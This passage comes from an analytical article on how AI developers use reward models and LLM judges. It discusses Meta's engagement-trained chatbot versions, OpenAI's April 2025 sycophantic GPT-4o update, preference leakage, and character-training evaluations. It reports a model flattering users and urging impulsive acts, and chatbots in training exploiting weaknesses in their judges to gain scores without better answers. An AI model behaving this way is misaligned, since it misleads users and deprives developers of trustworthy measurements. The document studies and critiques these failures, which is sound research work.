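The gold scores themselves are also open to doubt. The small reward models were trained on the gold model's choices, so they were trained to reproduce any consistent error in those choices. If the gold model overrates long answers, extra length raises the gold score even when it doesn't improve the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Their curves show how the small models depart from the gold model, but they can't reveal the gold model's own errors.

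### Version 12 of Meta's model

Meta's work on its AI characters is a rare public case in which a developer trained on ratings of engagement and then checked the result on real users. For each version, Meta first trained a reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Then, much as in the example with 16 replies, a chatbot wrote several replies to each message from real conversations, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest as a training example if its score passed a threshold. Meta also used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

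Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. They did this separately for prompts from ordinary users and from internal testing. The table compares these win rates with the changes in breadth (how regularly people used the product) and depth (how much active users used it) in the randomised tests that followed.

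| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
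| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic and was the only version to reduce depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed it to write replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They adopted a rule to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

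Version 12's fall in depth could have been tiny, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6% to −0.2%. Each version was compared with the one before it, and version 11 had just raised depth by 18.2%. If the changes multiply, version 12 still had about 15% more depth than version 10.

Overoptimisation is a plausible explanation, since the reward went up and engagement did not. But the evidence for the 65% rule is poor. Versions 11 and 14 also broke it, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14 on user traffic. If Meta had enforced the rule from the start, the rule would have blocked two of its best releases as well as one failure.

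Elsewhere they mention keeping win rates below 70%, which would separate version 12 from the others. But a threshold can always be chosen to exclude a single failure. Higher win rates on user traffic went with larger gains in breadth, with a correlation of about 0.85 without version 12 and 0.50 with it. Eight versions are far too few to tell whether results worsen sharply above 70% or version 12 was an exception for some other reason.

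The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 points for any other version. The three versions with the lowest win rates on internal traffic (8, 12 and 15) also had the smallest changes in breadth. Patterns like this are easy to find after the fact, and this one is less clear for depth. But it makes sense, because a chatbot that has learned to be more engaging in general should improve in both kinds of conversation.

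Meta had a second reward model that compared both replies and picked the better one. Meta did not use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, partly to keep it as a check. It also preferred version 12, in 66.8% of comparisons on user traffic. One would expect this from a high ρ, since both reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same kind of preference data.

Nie and colleagues also point to a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which made replies seem templated, and say that they changed the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. The rise doesn't appear in the paper's appendix, where the share of replies with an emoji is 20.2% for version 10, 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12. The two accounts may be based on different sets of prompts, but emoji use is similar for versions 11 and 12 in both, so emojis alone can't explain why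 version 12 failed and version 11 succeeded.

A chatbot's emoji use can rise during reinforcement learning even when emojis are not scored directly. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but over 120 training steps the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They infer that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. That may be part of the explanation, but the reward model still scored the surrounding words. If it gave high scores to excitable writing, and such writing usually comes with emojis, emoji use would increase as a side effect.

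A more direct test of the diagnosis would compare the finished version 12 with the copies Meta saved partway through its training. If the problem was overoptimisation, users should have engaged more with one of the earlier copies.

### What users' reactions reward

Meta tried rewarding what users do instead of a model's guess at what annotators prefer, which might avoid these problems. It trained models to predict five reactions to a reply: continuing the conversation, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictions of a continued conversation and a thumbs-up were consistent enough to keep.

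Nie and colleagues found four biases that make predictions of a thumbs-up unsafe to use directly as a reward. The first arises because users tend to save their thumbs-up for a final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up gives low scores to clarifying questions and high scores to long answers. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to give a user who asks about a basil plant a long answer instead of asking whether the pot has a drainage hole.

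Second, people often react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot says thank you or good night. The prediction model learns to associate pleasantries with approval just because both tend to come at the end. Nie and colleagues compare this to the flattery problem that OpenAI later had with ChatGPT.

The third bias is that some activities attract more approval than others. Suppose that 90% of reactions in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60% when users ask for images, and that both activities get equal numbers of reactions. A model that scored replies by activity alone would rank a reply that got a thumbs-up above one that got a thumbs-down 70% of the time (counting ties as half), which would look good by the standards of this field. If the developer only compared replies to the same message, relying on the activity would make little difference, unless the chatbot could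 earn a higher score by making an ordinary chat sound romantic.

Finally, the predictions depended too much on how the user already felt. Someone who was delighted with the previous answer will probably approve of the next one, so its score may reflect the previous answer more than the new one.

The error comes from using a thumbs-up after "good night" as a score for those words. The users weren't necessarily wrong or insincere, since they may have been reacting to a pleasant conversation.

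The user signals also gave no warning of version 12's failure. In a small study, predictions that a user would continue or give a thumbs-up correlated highly with the preference model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. A developer would reasonably have taken the rises in annotators' preferences, predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations as three signs of improvement.

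Meta now uses these user signals only to help rank candidate replies for its training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure as one reason. That suggests version 12 may have been trained directly on the signals. If so, its failure might be due more to them than to the annotators' preferences or to a win rate above 65%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

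OpenAI had a more serious failure with a similar signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

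The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose that making a reply more flattering costs 1 point on the main reward but gains 3 points on a new signal. If the new signal has a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

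$$-1(1-w) + 3w = 4w - 1$$

With a weight of 15%, the change is −0.4 and training discourages flattery. If the developer adds a second signal with the same weakness and the same weight, the combined weight is 30%, the change is +0.2 and training encourages it. A developer who tested each signal separately would have found nothing wrong. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results:

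- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy.
- In tests on a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

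OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test probably failed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in such tests. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up will flatter, and a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. In the example with 16 replies, this is like asking a second judge whose ρ is close to 1. Random assignment shows that the new model caused people to give more approval, but not that the approval was a sign of quality.

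The thumbs-up reward's contribution is less clear. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Measuring the contribution would require training the same update without that reward and comparing the two. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called the use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the problem, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an established part of how the company shapes its models, but the update gave that feedback its own reward.

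The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show that developers should trust their testers over their data. OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out fine, and if they object to half of all updates, an objection is weak evidence of a problem.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

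Long-term satisfaction should be a better target, since a user who enjoyed being told to quit her job may feel differently in six months. But it is harder to collect, and a model could still learn to raise it in unwanted ways, because people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

### Whether the method still works

Despite these failures, this kind of training has often succeeded. In Meta's randomised tests, six of the eight released versions increased both breadth and depth, and the other two each increased one of them. In four versions, both increases were statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the changes compounded from one version to the next, breadth rose by about 21% in total and depth by about 74%. Some of that came from new features such as pictures, but the ratings very likely had some value.

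We would expect this from the calculation with 16 replies, because half the gain in a score can be error and still leave a real improvement of the same size. A developer can make steady progress with a mediocre judge by taking small steps, collecting new data and checking the results with a measure other than the judge's score.

Meta has some experimental evidence that newer data helps. It trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from earlier versions. In a user test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This fits the idea that a model learns best from conversations like those it will have, although the experiment changed the prompts but not the reward model.

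The success is limited, however, because Meta's criterion was engagement itself. Version 12 counts as a failure because people used it less. An update that made the characters more flattering would have passed the same tests if people used the characters more as a result. The sycophantic GPT-4o might well have passed, since OpenAI's users liked it during testing.

Companies can check a reward model for engagement against a measure of users' behaviour, which is how Meta discovered the problem with version 12. Developers have no such measure for curiosity or warmth. A developer who trains a model for curiosity will probably have to check the result with another rating, which is more informative if its errors differ from those of the first.

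## Does scoring with a different judge give an independent check?

In the example with 16 replies, a second judge's scores showed the real gain only when its errors were unrelated to those of the judge used to pick the winner. For a quality such as warmth, developers can't see either judge's errors, so they have to work out from how each judge was made what the two might have in common.

### From the same judge to the user

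| Check on the trained model | What it can expose | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same prompt | Random variation between runs | All the judge's consistent preferences |
| Same model, new prompt | Mistakes caused by the wording of the criteria | The model's tastes and blind spots |
| Another model from the same family | Quirks of one version | Preferences that come from shared training data and methods |
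| A model from a different family | Habits of one company's models | Errors common to most language models, such as a shared idea of how a good assistant sounds |
| Human raters | Weaknesses that only language models have | A taste for length or flattery, and wrong guesses about what the user felt |
| Users' behaviour | Raters' wrong guesses about users | Approval of anything that keeps people talking, including flattery |

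The order is a rough guide, because a check's independence depends on how much it differs from the signal used as the reward. Users' approval was a poor check on OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had been rewarded for thumbs-ups. Users' behaviour was a more independent check on Meta's version 12, because that model's reward model had been trained on data from annotators.

Developers often treat the check in the fourth row as enough. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of how rewording a question changes benchmark results, swapped the language models that acted as judges and found that little changed. It points out that this shows only that the models agree with each other, and that they could all miss the same problems.

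### How much a related judge adds to the score

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues measured how a judge scores a model trained on the judge's own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the trained copies against each other.

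If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $A_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, the preference leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 38% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 62% of comparisons when Gemini judges, so the score is 24%. Li and colleagues found almost exactly this score for this pair, so changing the judge was enough to change the winner.

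They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text.

| Source of the training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the same family and series | 8.9% |
| Another model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

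The bias was nearly as strong when the connection was indirect. A developer could therefore train on text from a small model and check the result with a large one, without knowing that the small model had learned from the large one. The low figure in the last row may not mean the bias was small, because the judges were older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they judged less consistently, their win rates would have been closer to 50% whatever they preferred.

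One pair of judges from different families, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had a score of about zero (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with larger Qwen students). The score measures only how far two judges differ, so a score near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both had the same tastes and favoured the same student. A developer who trained on GPT-4o's text and checked the result with Llama would see close agreement in either case.

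Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so the bias probably doesn't depend on recognising them. Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for subjective ones such as writing, and ratings of engagement and warmth are surely subjective too.

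Li and colleagues compare leakage with *self-preference*, a judge's bias towards its own answers. They measured how much higher models ranked on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. The judge ranked one place higher, and three Vicuna models, which they treat as its students, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage can matter more than self-preference, but a difference of one place for one model and a total of four places for three others is too little data to show which bias is larger.

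In comparisons that people had also judged, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its outputs, and its two error rates differed by 17.8 points. A prompt meant to reduce this bias did not help, as the gap was then 18.3 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

### A check that caught one failure and missed another

In the experiments on preference leakage, the related model mostly wrote the training text. When it only chose between pairs of replies, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. The effect may not be as small when a judge is used as a reward, because reinforcement learning can run for much longer and search for whatever the judge overrates.

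Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this for the general quality of replies. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score replies from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to give the same scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained chatbots using each small judge's scores as the reward, and used gpt-oss-120b to check the chatbots' replies.

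The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of replies (Krippendorff's alpha), and how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the chatbots changed during training.

| Small judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's score for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Peaked, then fell |
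| 4B, reasoning not copied | 0.851 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Kept rising |

In every case, the small judge's own score rose almost to the maximum. Agreement on the fixed replies barely predicted the result of the check. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01, yet scores fell with one and rose with the other. The judge with the highest agreement of the five was one of those that failed.

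The last two rows make reasoning judges look more successful than they were. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot trained with the 4B judge, and found that it consistently exploited weaknesses in the judges instead of giving better answers. gpt-oss-120b still gave the outputs high scores after they rewrote its prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this behaviour.

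The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. In the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 gave the 8B chatbot a win rate of 89.6%, close to those of two far more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It judged answers to different questions and compared them in pairs instead of scoring them singly, so changing the prompt and the format did not stop the exploit either.

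The transfer was only partial. The same chatbot scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, although a chatbot trained with a pairwise judge reached 86.2% on them by similar means. Chatbots based on two other models scored lower on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI. Using Gemini 2.5 as the judge, which the benchmark allows, would have better tested whether the exploit works on another company's model.

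Liu and colleagues conclude that copying the larger judge's reasoning was essential for training chatbots that the larger judge scores highly. An obvious explanation is that a small judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b also learns its weaknesses, so both judges make the same mistakes. If so, the score rose partly because the judge used for the reward was so similar to the judge used for the check.

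Yet the same check did work for the other small judges. The judge used for the check had supplied all their training labels too, but its scores still fell, revealing that something was wrong. A fall in a related judge's score is therefore strong evidence of a problem, because the two judges disagree despite everything they share. A rise is much weaker evidence of improvement, since shared errors would also produce one.

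People eventually found the failure by reading the outputs, which was easy because they were plainly bad. If a chatbot had learned a subtler way to score well, such as flattery, these readers might have liked its outputs too.

### A stronger grader that takes no part in training

One way to reduce this problem is to keep the checking judge out of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small Qwen chatbots to answer medical and scientific questions, using rewards from either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The stronger gpt-oss-120b graded the finished chatbots but provided no rewards or training labels.

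Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion as true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. When gpt-oss-20b was the judge, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false marks in all four settings. Even so, chatbots trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight tests. The researchers conclude that better judgments don't always produce better chatbots. They suggest that ratings help because they distinguish between replies that would tie under true-or-false marks, which gives the chatbot more differences to learn from.

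Because gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b belong to the same family, finer ratings could also pass on more of the family's preferences, and a grader that shares them would reward the result. With the unrelated Qwen judge, ratings did better in only three of eight tests. That fits a family effect, but it also fits the possibility that ratings help only when the judge is capable. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on one medical test. The standard for accuracy was not fully separate either, because gpt-oss-120b was one of the three models whose majority vote decided which judgments were correct. A grader from a third company would help separate the two explanations at little cost.

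### Whether more judges help

Any single judge might share the reward's errors, so a developer could use several judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much the extra judges help. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

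The judges' errors had an average correlation $\bar\phi$ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. If the errors of a reward and a second judge had a correlation of 0.39, the second judge would overstate the gain in the best-of-16 example by 39%.

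All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those the answer was wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have given the same wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

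Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and if 45 of 100 people chose a label, nine models that also chose it are not clearly wrong. They still don't provide nine separate opinions, though. The figure was also about 2.0 on a test in which the judges chose the better of two replies, which is closer to how developers rate engagement.

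Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when averaging helps. Suppose each judge's error has a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own, and that these parts are independent. For the average of $J$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the shared and individual error variances are both 0.5, the total error variance is 1 for one judge, 0.6 for the average of five judges and 0.505 for the average of a hundred. Averaging a hundred judges removes nearly all of the individual error but none of the shared error, which a chatbot in training can still exploit.

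The developer also can't find the error the judges share by studying their scores. Suppose every judge gives the basil reply a 4. The reply may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 3 and every judge may have added a point for the friendly tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. Disagreement between judges reveals only their individual errors, and judges who agree perfectly may all be wrong by any amount. Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel.

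In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had judges pick the best of 32 answers from a very weak model. Picking by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems where one was available. Averaging also reduced how much the panel overrated the answers it picked, but none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average.

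The researchers could make this measurement because mathematics problems have an answer key. Open-ended prompts have none, so the researchers compared two outside judges from different model families as possible standards. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on the open-ended prompts. Whether a panel seemed to pick good replies to the open-ended prompts depended on which judge the researchers trusted, and they had no human ratings to decide between the two.

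### When the teacher marks the work

The same questions arise when developers train a model's personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the character training that companies use. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or sycophantic, and trained three small models to adopt each character. They used a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, in both the training and the evaluation.

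| Step | Model |
|---|---|
| Write the preferred replies, in character | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Write the rejected replies, out of character | The model in training |
| Write reflections on its character and talk to itself, as further training text | The model in training |
| Judge which of two traits a reply expresses | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Judge which of two replies is more coherent | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Identify the character when a prompt tells the model to drop it | A separate classifier |

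GLM-4.5-Air did not give reward scores, so the trained models could not search for its weaknesses as Liu and colleagues' chatbots did. But they learned to write like it, which was the situation with the most leakage in Li and colleagues' experiments. The lower figure of 5.2% doesn't apply here, even though both training methods are called direct preference optimization, because GLM-4.5-Air wrote the preferred replies instead of only choosing them.

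For the trait test, the researchers let each trained model choose which of two traits to adopt, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and GLM-4.5-Air classified which one the reply showed. Training on the loving character made the three models' rankings of about 150 traits much more similar, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The training clearly changed the models, but if GLM-4.5-Air expresses love through phrases that people find cloying, it would teach the models those phrases and then label them as loving.

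Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the coherence results. GLM-4.5-Air preferred the fully trained models to models that had only received a prompt in 57% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the model. A bias toward its own style could explain some of that. But it also preferred the fully trained models in 75% to 88% of comparisons with models that had stopped training after learning from its replies. Leakage is an unlikely explanation for that result, because both groups had already learned its style and the later training used text that the small models had written themselves.

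The classifier is ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to tell which of the 11 characters had produced a reply. In one test, a model's first reply was out of character and the user then asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.86 to 0.95 for the fully trained models and 0.66 to 0.84 for those whose training had stopped earlier. This is good evidence that the characters persist, and it doesn't depend on GLM-4.5-Air's judgments.

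A high classifier score doesn't show that the characters are the intended ones, however. The researchers trained the classifier on replies they had labelled with the intended character. If every "loving" model opened with "Dear friend", the classifier could score perfectly by looking for those words, even if readers found the replies cold. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce "bias and circularity", and say that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings. Feng and colleagues had experts rate the personalities they created, while Wan and colleagues relied on Gemini to judge a chatbot trained for curiosity.

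### Other judges for the same characters

Two later papers used different judges. In *EigenBench* (2025), six small models, none of them GLM-4.5-Air, judged each other's replies against Maiya and colleagues' description of the loving character. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 1426, the version trained to be loving scored 1573, and a version with the description in its prompt scored 1579.

These scores come from shares of a total. With $N$ models, a share of $t$ gives a score of

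$$1500 + 400\log_{10}(Nt)$$

so 1426 corresponds to a share of 11% and 1573 to 25%. The method also uses each model's share as the weight of its opinion as a judge, on the assumption that a more loving model is a better judge of love. The trained and prompted versions therefore had about 52% of the weight between them. If both had come to think that gushing replies are loving, the method would have counted their opinion more heavily because they gushed. The researchers could easily check this by recalculating the scores from the other four models' judgments.

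*EigenBench* also compares models' judgments with people's. When judging replies against a description of universal kindness, people disagreed with models about as much as they disagreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the replies came from ordinary models that had not been trained for kindness, and Liu and colleagues' small judges also agreed closely with their check until training began.

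*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, applies the same method to all 11 characters in a Qwen model, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the judges. On average, training raised a model's score for its intended character by 156 points, or about two and a half times the base model's share. This supports Maiya and colleagues' main result with judges much less closely related to the teacher, although the trained models were again among the judges.

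The preprint also reports changes that the original tests were not designed to find. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the base model for being "misaligned", or giving subtly harmful advice, while the model trained to give such advice scored 115 points above it. Training for goodness raised the goodness score by only 15 points, and training for any other character, including the loving one, lowered it. The judges assessed replies to moral dilemmas, where sarcasm may look worse than it would in casual conversation. Even so, a developer who changed the judge but asked it only about sarcasm would have missed these changes.

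None of these tests shows whether people find the loving models loving. Outsiders know even less about commercial models because, as Maiya and colleagues note, companies have not disclosed all the details of their character training. In the procedure Amanda Askell described, the model in training also ranks its own replies. If a developer then uses that model to score the result for warmth or curiosity, the score belongs in one of the top two rows of the first table, however carefully the developer words the criteria.

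A developer that publishes such a score, for example in a new model's system card, can help readers judge it by naming the models that wrote the training replies, ranked them and scored the result. It would help even more to report what people thought of a sample of the replies when they didn't know which trait the developer had trained for.

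## How can a rating be tested before anyone relies on it?

One LLM rating of how engaged patients are in psychotherapy has been tested more thoroughly than most ratings of chatbots. A developer could run the same tests on a rating of how engaging a chatbot is.

### From 120 questions to eight

*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of 1,131 therapy sessions with 155 patients at a German university clinic. The researchers started from a published theory that covers the causes of engagement (such as motivation), the effort patients make during and between sessions, and results such as fewer symptoms. ChatGPT used the theory to write 120 questions, each to be answered with a rating from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running on a local computer, then answered every question for each part of every transcript.

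The researchers dropped questions whose ratings bunched together or were only weakly related to the other ratings. They ranked the remaining questions by how well the ratings correlated with questionnaires that patients and therapists had filled in, and kept the top eight. At least five of the eight are about homework or other work between sessions, although the model was given only what people said during sessions.

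The scale's reliability (McDonald's omega) was 0.953. Omega measures how closely the answers to the eight questions rise and fall together, so a high value is unsurprising when three of the questions mention homework. A high omega doesn't show that another model, or a person reading the transcripts, would give the same scores.

The table shows how the patients' average scores correlated with the questionnaires.

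| Questionnaire | Who filled it in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation for therapy | Patient | 0.413 |
| Relationship with the therapist | Patient | 0.376 |
| Coping with problems | Patient | 0.337 |
| Effort between sessions | Therapist | 0.390 |
| Relationship with the patient | Therapist | 0.406 |
| Symptoms later in therapy | Patient | −0.304 |

This is a good kind of convergent evidence, because having a model read a transcript is a very different method from having a patient answer a questionnaire. The correlations are modest, but patients' and therapists' ratings of their relationship correlated at only 0.416.

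The discriminant evidence is weaker. A scale mostly about homework should correlate best with effort between sessions, but it correlated slightly better with motivation and with the therapist's view of the relationship. It may be measuring a general impression that therapy is going well. The measure of effort was also a single question to the therapist, who may not know what the patient does at home.

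The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the questions for their correlations with these same questionnaires. To allow for this, they repeatedly chose questions using two thirds of the patients and tested them on the other third. In these tests, higher scores still went with more motivation and effort. But the correlations in the table come from the full sample, so they are probably a little too high.

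The scale did worst on a test of whether its questions measure one quality. If they do, a single hidden quantity should account for all the correlations between them. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the data depart from that pattern. Researchers usually want it below 0.08, but it was 0.108 here, and 0.135 in patients whose data were not used to choose the questions. Other measures of fit were good, and Eberhardt and colleagues cite evidence that RMSEA can exaggerate problems in simple models. A likely explanation for the high RMSEA is that the homework questions have something in common that the other questions don't share. Two patients could then get the same score, one for doing homework and the other for arriving ready to talk.

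The researchers scored recordings of finished sessions, so no one had trained the patients or therapists to raise the score. If a clinic began paying therapists by the score, they could raise it by discussing homework in every session, even if patients did no more of it. The correlation of 0.390 would then be poor evidence about the new scores.

### Replacing a human coder

Before psychologists replace trained coders with a language model, they need to check that the model gives the same scores when they run it again and agrees with the coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. They also need to check that its scores correlate with outside measures as the coders' scores do. These outside measures matter most when the model and the coders disagree, because they help show which scores are better.

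These checks need two sets of data. The psychologists use the first set to compare models, study the mistakes and rewrite the instructions. They then freeze the instructions and test them on the second set, which they haven't used before. If the behaviour is rare, the first set should contain roughly equal numbers of cases with and without it, but the test set should have the natural mix. Accuracy is a poor measure on such a test set. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies contained a curious question, for example, a judge that never found one would be right 98% of the time.

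The result also depends on whether the psychologists compare scores for single replies or averages over many. If a judge's score for one reply has a reliability of 0.30, its mean score over 25 replies has a reliability of about 0.91 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to compare two models but not to score the individual replies that a developer rewards in training.

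### Choosing between replies to the same message

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings even if the judge always fails to pick the better reply to a message. In this example, a judge scores two replies to each of two messages.

| Message | Reply | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limp basil | A | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Limp basil | B | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Tax form | A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
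| Tax form | B | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Across all four replies, the correlation is 0.92 because people and the judge both rate the chatbot higher on plants than on tax. But within each topic, the judge rates the worse reply higher, so a developer would get better replies by choosing at random than by using the judge.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 user messages from Chatbot Arena. Each message had four replies from Llama models, which differed in size or instructions or were simply second attempts. GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with stored reference scores. His main measure is recovery:

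$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best reply} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

A judge that always picks the best reply gets 100%, and one that picks at random gets 0%.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among replies to the same message. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Differences between messages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores. One can therefore split the overall correlation into a part between messages and a part within them:

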